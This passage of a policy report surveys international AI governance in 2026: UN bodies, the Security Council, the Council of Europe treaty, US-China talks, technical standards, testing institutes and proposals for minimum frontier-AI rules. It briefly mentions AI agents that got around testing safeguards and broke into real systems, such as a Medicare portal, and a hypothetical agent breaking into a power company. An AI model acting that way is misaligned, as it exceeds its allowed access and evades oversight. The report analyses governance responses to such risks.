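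The General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for the Dialogue's second session in New York in May 2027. The Panel's next annual report will inform that session, according to beSpacific's *UN* (2026).

Agreement on these bodies has weakened since 2025. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

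In November a much larger group, 57 countries, voted against a Russian draft whose title expressed support for both bodies. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it with 79 votes in favour. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. There were 42 abstentions according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) and 47 according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

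The draft warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive discussions there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Many of the 57 countries had supported the Panel in February, so the vote doesn't show that they all oppose a UN role in AI. It does show that a majority can now pass a text on AI without most of the rich democracies. The full Assembly takes up the draft in December, but its resolutions do not legally bind states.

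### What the Security Council could order

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every state without each one ratifying them. Under the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to international peace. It can then order sanctions or authorise force, and all members must carry out its decisions. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Any of the five can abstain without blocking it.

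The Council has used these powers to write general rules. Resolution 1540, which it passed unanimously in 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A committee collects reports on what states have done but doesn't punish those that have done little. A similar resolution for AI could require every state to make its developers report any loss of control over a model. The Council could legally pass one if it treated such accidents as a threat to peace.

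France made roughly that argument on 23 September 2026, when its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a briefing on frontier AI. He argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use in cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Council first discussed AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). But the Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 briefing as the first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

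Among the invited speakers, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman asked for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks. Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Resolution 1540 already covers part of that ban, because it obliges states to outlaw the making of biological weapons by non-state groups, whatever tools they use. A new resolution could also require developers to build in safeguards.

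The veto makes this unlikely for now. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council at a briefing that it and similar bodies should share best practices and not set up a global regulatory scheme. The briefing involved no vote, so the United States did not have to use its veto. Council members that want more have so far only issued statements. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes one that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on 31 December 2025.

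The same veto would let the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, block any penalty against themselves. The Council could in theory sanction a small state that sheltered a reckless laboratory.

### Principles from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the summits

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, when they had 47 adherents, including the EU. Under the principles, governments and companies should make AI systems transparent, robust and accountable. The OECD can adopt decisions that bind its members, but it issued the AI Principles as a recommendation, which is not legally binding. China has not adhered to them, but it accepted a similar set of principles through the G20 in 2019.

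Through the *Hiroshima Process*, which Japan began as G7 host in 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct with eleven actions for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code since February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire on topics such as how they find risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The scheme puts companies' practices in a common format, which the American frontier laws do not do. But participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify the answers. A company that failed to follow the safeguards it described would face no fine under the scheme, though it could under California's law.

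UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has the widest membership of these organisations. Its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, which covers subjects that frontier laws omit, including culture, gender and the environment. UNESCO helps governments assess how ready their laws and institutions are for AI, but each government decides whether to act on the results. The United States was not a member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

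The G7 can move faster than these organisations because it has few members and no formal procedure. At the 2026 summit in France, G7 leaders agreed on measures to protect children, including coordinated action against AI-generated images of sexual abuse. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the commitments include replacing isolated national regulations with a harmonised framework among advanced economies. That would be closer to a common rulebook than anything the UN has produced, though it concerns child safety and leaves out China. The G7 has no staff or legal powers, so each government must turn the commitments into law.

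The G20 includes both the United States and China but, like the G7, it works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that AI would be at its centre, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Britain can put incident reporting on the agenda, but it would need American and Chinese agreement to get it into the leaders' declaration.

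The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Governments also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's legislators later built on that practice in a binding rule.

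The summits have agreed on less about safety since then. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration in Paris in February 2025, and the hosts in New Delhi a year later gave more attention to AI's benefits for development. Geneva will host the next summit in 2027. The series has no permanent secretariat and each host chooses the themes, so no office checks whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul.

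### The Council of Europe's treaty, clause by clause

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, is the first AI treaty meant to bind the states that join. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it applies to catastrophic risk only where an AI system threatens these.

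Article 30 opens the convention to the Council's members, the EU and the non-member states that helped to write it, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Under Article 31, other states can be invited to join after the convention takes effect, if the existing parties agree unanimously. China did not help to write the convention, so any single party could block it from joining.

Under Article 3, the convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a state must address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". The EU can rely on its AI Act. The United States could try to argue that voluntary guidance is appropriate, and the convention has no court that could overrule it. This is the most damaging clause for minimum rules on frontier developers, all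 of which are private companies in the United States.

A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. Article 3 also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a test like the one in which OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, because health data involves privacy, but it probably wouldn't cover a test that damaged only a company's servers.

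The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states that join it to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems throughout their use, and to give people a remedy when a system violates their human rights. Article 16 also tells them to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It doesn't name any such uses, set a compute threshold or require developers to test models before release.

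Each party to the treaty must set up or name an effective oversight body at home, and must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it can't inspect a company or fine a state. If two parties disagree, they try to settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice.

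The Council of Europe's convention on AI takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. It had not taken effect by late 2025, although its signatories by then included the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and the current administration has little reason to seek ratification. The convention would set a minimum by requiring its parties to have some system of risk management and legal remedies, but two parties could comply with very different levels of safety.

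### China's proposed organisation

In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered the city as its headquarters. The column in The Indian Express, written in the weeks after the September Security Council meeting, still lists it as something Beijing "has proposed". Even with a headquarters and political support, it would have no legal powers until states agreed on a founding charter that set out membership, voting and duties.

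At the Council, China's ambassador Fu Cong invited countries to join his government's initiative for global AI governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. This may not be the proposed organisation, since China also has a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from 2023. The proposed organisation appeals to developing countries mainly because it promises them access to technology. Nothing in Beijing's public case for it suggests that it would inspect Chinese laboratories.

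### The United States and China as a body of two

The United States and China host most frontier AI developers, so an agreement between them could matter more than a declaration by a hundred other countries. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

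The Trump administration returned to the subject in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors (GCSP, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House published a fact sheet committing the countries to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

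That gap would matter if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during an internal test. If the agreement covers only attacks by third parties, the US government would not have to call Beijing, but if it covers any loss of control, the government would have to decide within hours whether to reveal a weakness in one of the country's leading laboratories.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that US and Chinese officials planned to use a dialogue in Shenzhen that month to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in the city on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent announced a different result, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions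 that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle on its own would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither version includes a specific weapon,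 a test or a way for one side to check the other. The Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the meeting.

Trump went further. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together unless they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He also spoke of "joint guardrails". VOA's and Rediff's accounts of the summit do not mention the alert channel or any exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear how much of the September plan the two governments have carried out. The United States and China now have a forum for talks and an oral understanding about weapons, but they impose no common duty on the companies that build the models.

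### Who wants international authority, and over what

The United States opposes any international body with authority over AI. Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology. But the administration accepts exchanges of good practice and direct deals with China. It also seeks influence abroad through a strategy that CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as exporting American chips, models and standards until other countries depend on them. The US government could switch off Fable 5 worldwide with one letter, and an international regulator would require it to give up some of that control.

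China supports a central role for the UN and voted for the Russian text. In the Council, Fu Cong attacked certain major powers for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, and he asked companies to accept regulation by law. But Beijing would give up little by supporting a UN that discusses AI and spreads access to it. The British think tank Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that let outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes. China's position on inspection could change if the United States offered the same access.

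The EU wants international rules but disagrees with Russia and China about who should write them. When the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, the EU stressed the independence of the scientists and the participation of companies and civil society. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report, 尚 and 谭 (2026) write that Russia wants talks between governments only, with decisions made by consensus and each state choosing its own controls. They also report that Barrot urged countries to write rules together within the UN. Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France intended to join the race for frontier models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), so even the strongest European supporter of common rules wants AI developers of its own, whose interests it would have to protect.

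The middle powers are divided. In September, 22 leaders signed a call for control of frontier AI, asking states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories, and Biometric Update reports that Singapore's foreign minister then proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. India did not sign. Brazil's president criticised companies for bypassing the UN, and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, has pressed for fair inclusion in making the rules. Zambia abstained on the Russian text because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue. These governments would consider minimum rules incomplete if they limited dangerous models without addressing access to useful ones.

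### Why bodies that need consensus stall

An agreement reached by consensus can be no stricter than its least willing member accepts. Suppose five countries are negotiating a deadline for reporting AI incidents, and their preferences are one day, three days, fifteen days, thirty days and no deadline. Each can block the result, so they will likely agree only that companies should report "in a timely manner". A vote would produce a specific deadline, but the countries that lost could ignore it. If one of them hosts the laboratories, the deadline would apply only where few incidents begin. Chatham House makes the same complaint about the UN's recent digital agreements.

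UN talks on cyberattacks show how long international agreement can take. The first group of government experts met in 2004 and could not agree on a report. In 2013 a later group accepted that international law applies to cyberspace, and in 2015 another agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia, which had taken part in the 2015 group, denies responsibility.

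The next group broke down in 2017 over how the laws on self-defence and armed conflict apply to cyberattacks. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both ended in 2021 by reaffirming the same eleven norms, and the permanent body that has since replaced them still cannot make binding rules.

The Indian Express column draws two lessons from this history: norms need the main adversaries to take part in negotiating them, and AI changes too fast for a ten-year process. The column also defends the norms because they built habits of consultation and a common language. They gave governments a standard to cite when accusing another state of an attack, which has some value, though it did not restore power in Ukraine or stop later attacks.

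Minimum rules for frontier AI are easier to agree on than the cyber norms in some ways and harder in others. The cyber norms asked governments to restrain their own spies and soldiers, while rules for frontier AI would mostly restrain a few private companies, which governments find easier to accept. Those companies' chief executives have also asked for rules. But no government in 2015 believed that its economic future depended on having the best hackers, whereas Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins".

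Chatham House expects lasting cooperation only after a crisis makes inaction more damaging than coordination. The incidents of 2026 were a mild test of that idea. Within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, the Panel had issued its brief, 22 leaders had signed their call, the Security Council had met, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel. None of these steps created a legal duty for developers. A worse incident might lead to such duties, but the norms that followed the serious attack on Ukraine's power grid remained voluntary.

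## How technical standards and shared testing could align national rules

Governments can align their rules without a treaty if each writes the same technical standard into its own law. A technical standard sets out requirements or methods for a product or an organisation, such as how to test a plug or keep records of faults. Most standards are voluntary, and a standard gains legal force only when a law or regulator refers to it.

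### Who writes the standards

The standards organisation ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Both organisations' members are national standards bodies, one per country. Experts write a draft, and the national bodies comment on it and then vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the countries active in the committee vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also publishes standards related to AI. Its members are governments, though companies take part in the technical work.

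Europe's equivalents of ISO and IEC are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations made up of national standards bodies. They can adopt an ISO/IEC text as a European standard, as they did for basic AI vocabulary. But only bodies from the EU and its closest trading partners may vote on standards that the European Commission has requested. British experts can help draft such a standard, but Britain cannot vote on it.

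### From a request to a legal presumption

The AI Act's standards for high-risk systems show how the process works and how long it can take. The table tracks EN 18286, the quality-management standard.

| Step | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in a joint committee, JTC 21 | From 2021 |
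| Enquiry | National bodies and the public comment on the draft | Late 2025 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission checks the text and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. A maker of hiring software that applies EN 18286 gets this presumption for its quality-management system but not for the accuracy of its software. A company that doesn't follow the standard can still comply with the Act, but it has to show how.

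The original deadline for all the requested standards was April 2025, and the second was August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two organisations took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at the enquiry could skip the formal vote. Any comments from that enquiry would then wait for the next version. Even so, the first citation came nearly three and a half years after the first request. The risk-management standard had only reached the enquiry in May 2026, and EU legislators had to postpone the duties that depend on it.

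As a fallback, the European Commission can write its own *common specifications*, which carry the same presumption. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

Even if they were finished, these standards would have little effect on frontier developers, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, while the developers of the largest models rely on the Code of Practice. American frontier laws give standards a weaker role. California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it does not presume that developers who follow a standard comply with the law.

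### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. ISO does not issue certificates itself. An outside auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects failures. The company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers.

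An auditor can certify a developer under ISO/IEC 42001 without testing its models. If one developer accepts that 5 percent of attempts to get past its safeguards will succeed and another accepts 0.1 percent, both can be certified as long as they followed a documented process to reach their figure. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. The discovery in June 2026 that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards does not contradict the certificate, which never measured how well those safeguards resist attack.

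The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve for the AI Act's quality-management duty because the two define risk differently. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while the ISO standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which a company judges in relation to its own objectives. If a hiring tool is biased, a lawsuit is a risk to the employer's objectives, but the Act is concerned with harm to the applicants. The ISO standard does require companies to assess effects on individuals, so the difference is one of emphasis and purpose. EN 18286 is closer to the Act, but like the ISO standard, it covers how an organisation works and does not certify that any particular model is safe.

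### The trade rule that favours international standards

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already requires members to use relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete "as a basis" for any technical regulations they need. A member may depart from these standards if the standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Legitimate objectives include national security and the protection of human health or safety.

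Peru won a case under this article in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, while an international food standard let sellers use it for other species with a label such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Peru, as the complaining country, had to prove that the international standard would have protected consumers well enough. A country that challenged the EU for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 would likewise have to show that the standard serves the AI Act's aims, which would be hard because the two treat risk differently.

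Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade could work against strict AI rules. If ISO adopted a weak standard for testing frontier models, a country that demanded more would be easier to challenge than it is today, when no such standard exists, so the standard would act partly as a ceiling. The country would still have some protection, because Article 2.4 makes an exception for ineffective standards and the burden of proof falls on the challenger.

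The article also applies only to goods, and online access to a model is probably a service. It covers rules on a product's characteristics and related production methods, so it might not cover a rule on labellers' pay. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses a dispute can usually block the result by appealing.

### The network of testing institutes

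Standards for frontier models will need tests that different countries can run and trust. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has worked on this since 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). China is not a member. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where members also refocused its mandate on the science of measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain coordinates the network, which has no power to make a developer submit a model or to block a release.

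It has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, held in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran similar tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model to see how far their methods agreed. The second, published in 2025, measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards worked better in some languages and against some kinds of harm than others, and automated graders did not always agree with human ones.

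The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The institutes mainly wanted to find problems in their testing methods, so the results do not rank the models. Most frontier developers are American, but the United States is not among the nine participants that UK AISI lists.

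### Why two institutes can get different scores

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a difficult hacking task each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20 percent. An institute that allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds will report about 89 percent, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8 to the power of 10, or roughly 11 percent. Both figures are correct, but the ten-attempt figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the one-attempt figure is more relevant if a single failure would raise the alarm.

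Two institutes can get different scores for the same model by chance. If the model solves half of a large set of tasks and each institute draws 50 of them at random, their scores will differ by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time. The institutes could reduce this difference by using the same tasks or more tasks, but good cyber and biology tasks are expensive to write.

Two institutes can also get different results for the same agent because they test it differently. One may give the agent better software tools or more computing time. One may test the public version, which refuses dangerous requests, while the other measures ability by testing a version without those refusals. Graders may disagree over a partly correct answer. Bugs in the test environment can make a capable agent fail, and staff may not notice unless they read the records of its attempts.

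The European Commission's checklist for judging European standards asks for reproducible tests that can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. An evaluation of a frontier AI model would have difficulty meeting that criterion unless the standard fixed the number of attempts, the tools and the grading.

### What it would take to accept another country's test

The WTO agreement encourages members to accept each other's tests but lets them require proof that the other country's testers are competent. To accept a British frontier evaluation under mutual recognition, such as a test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks, Japan would need to check at least five things.

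Both governments must use the same *threat model*, meaning a description of who might misuse the AI model and how. A test of whether a model can help a beginner break into a small company is little evidence of whether it can help a skilled team attack a railway. Developers' own thresholds would not help, since they can differ between companies.

The British testers also need enough access. If they can only send prompts to the finished product, they may miss abilities that its safeguards hide. Their report would have to state whether they had a version that doesn't refuse requests, how long they had it, and whether it was the same version Japan would admit. The result may no longer hold if the developer trains the model further.

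*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and extra training. If a test finds a dangerous ability, regulators in another country, such as Japan, can accept the result even if the testers made little effort. A finding that the ability is absent is much weaker evidence without strong elicitation, because a determined attacker might try harder. Under an agreement, countries could therefore accept positive findings readily and require a minimum level of elicitation for negative ones.

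Japan would also want to know that the evaluator is independent. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for early access has a reason to avoid offending that developer. A government may also be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion. Joint testing could reduce both problems, as could giving Japan the right to repeat a sample of the tests.

Secrecy makes this harder to verify. If the institute publishes its biology questions, they may help someone build a weapon, and developers could train their models to pass. The institute may also have promised to protect the developer's trade secrets. Japan could send a few security-cleared staff to inspect the records in Britain, but the United States and China do not trust each other enough to do the same.

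Governments faced a similar problem with security products such as firewalls, and about thirty countries now accept each other's certificates for them under the Common Criteria arrangement. Since 2014 most automatic recognition has covered only the lower levels of scrutiny, and a country can refuse it on national security grounds. Governments would want to keep that right on matters such as dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models.

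Under a more modest agreement, countries would share measurements but judge the results themselves. For example, Britain would report that a model solved 40 of 50 tasks under agreed conditions, and Japan would decide whether that was too many. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister of state, Tan Kiat How, took a similar position in September 2026. He wanted more consistent measurement and agreement on when extra safeguards should start, without every country regulating AI in the same way. Agreeing on when safeguards should start goes further than sharing measurements, because it requires a common threshold.

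### Proposals for a common technical language

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "nutrition label" for AI systems, a machine-readable file that travels with the product. It would report measures of bias, energy use and the origin of the training data, and each country's law would still decide what is acceptable. As a precedent, they cite the *software bill of materials*, a list of a program's components, which spread without a treaty after the US government began to require it from suppliers.

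*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, uses "regulatory interoperability" to mean deliberate overlap between countries' rules, including the adoption of one standard in several laws. According to the report, one purpose of this overlap is to stop companies from seeking out the most convenient regulator.

Shared formats and tests would cut the cost of complying in several countries. In the two-country game, this lowers k, the saving from lax rules, and so weakens one reason to relax them. It would not change m, the activity a lax country can attract, or make governments bear the harm they cause abroad. The proposed label also leaves out the risks that frontier laws address. A system could report its energy use and data sources accurately and still help someone attack a power station. Even on bias, Wasi and colleagues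 let companies choose among fairness measures, because no single definition suits every case, so two labels might not be comparable.

Critics say that standards bodies are too slow, and the European timeline supports this criticism. Standards for measurement methods might last longer than standards for particular capabilities, which a new model can make obsolete within months. The emergency measures of 2025 were meant to speed up the work, but fewer people drafted the texts and national bodies could lose their final vote.

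The complaint about industry influence is harder to check. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, told the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI Act's standards. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. An association for small businesses leads the working group that drafts the quality and risk standards. But the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them, and the Commission holds no official figures. An "independent" could be a consultant with a large technology company as a client. Head counts also don't show how much time each expert can spend on drafting, and companies that pay staff to do it have an advantage.

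On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). EU courts have ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this right covers a standard only after it has been cited, so the public has a right to see EN 18286 but not the minutes that explain how its wording was agreed.

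Poorer countries have the least influence. Kenya is the only African member of the testing network, and although many developing countries belong to ISO, few can pay experts to spend years on drafts. Governments without their own technical staff may adopt the finished standards because they have no alternative. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that African countries often turn ITU standards into policy, and that Chinese companies were proposing standards there for facial recognition. For such a government, a common standard would end fragmentation on terms written by other countries' companies. Wasi and colleagues suggest free reference software, cheap ways to comply and help with training. These would make a standard easier to use, but a country would still need experts on the committee to change the standard's requirements.

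## What the proposed minimum rules for frontier AI would require

Common tests help governments only if developers have to take them. Since 2024, companies, campaigners and heads of government have proposed duties that would apply to frontier developers everywhere. Six of these proposals stand out, though none is law.

### The six proposals

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to assess its models before release, define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, protect the weights of unreleased models, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits.

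In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and other non-profit groups launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Red lines are uses or abilities of AI that governments would forbid everywhere. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the French version of the campaign's website, lists more than 300 prominent supporters. The supporters wanted governments to agree on the lines by the end of 2026, but the appeal doesn't specify any, and governments had agreed on none by early December.

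The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, launched a plan for a global compact on extreme AI risks in Geneva in July 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026), the plan recommends extra safety measures for models trained with about 10^26 to 10^27 operations, tests before public release, and reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours.

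Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Governments signed the other two, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September 2026) and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (9 November 2026). In the table, a dash means the proposal has no such duty. The think tank's column is based on Free Press Journal's account, and Amodei's column covers only his three steps.

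| Duty | Seoul commitments | Red-lines appeal | Strategic Foresight Group | Amodei's steps | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each company's own | – | 10^26 to 10^27 operations | – | Capability, no level given | – |
| Testing before release | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Testing, no date given |
| Independent evaluation | As appropriate | – | – | Yes | Yes | Where appropriate |
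| Incident reports to other states | – | – | Reports due, recipient unclear | – | Yes | "Value" recognised |
| Security of weights | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ability to shut down | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Banned uses or capabilities | Each company's own | Yes, none specified | – | – | – | – |
| Limits on pace | Stop above own limit | – | – | Yes | – | – |

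The proposals are also vague about how much, by when, and what happens to those who don't comply.

| Proposal | Number | Deadline | Who must act | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | Frameworks by February 2025 | The companies that signed | None |
| Red-lines appeal | None | Agreement by the end of 2026 | Governments | Enforcement demanded, no penalty specified |
| Strategic Foresight Group | 10^26 to 10^27 operations | Reports in about 72 hours | Governments and developers | None reported |
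| Amodei's steps | None | None | Companies, then governments | None |
| Call for Control | None | None | Companies, governments, UN members | None |
| Paris Call | None | None | Governments, developers, researchers | None |

### The Call for Control

The leaders of Norway and Finland head the signatories to the Call for Control. They published it two days before the UN Security Council's briefing on frontier AI. Its text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories refer to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They then make a separate request of companies, governments and UN members.

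The Call asks companies for "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It also asks them to give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a law can make testing mandatory for every company, and the Call does not ask governments to pass one.

They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya is a signatory but the United States is not, so the government most likely to hold a report on an American developer's agent has not promised to share it with Kenya.

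Finally, the Call asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Call doesn't say what the thresholds are or who would set them.

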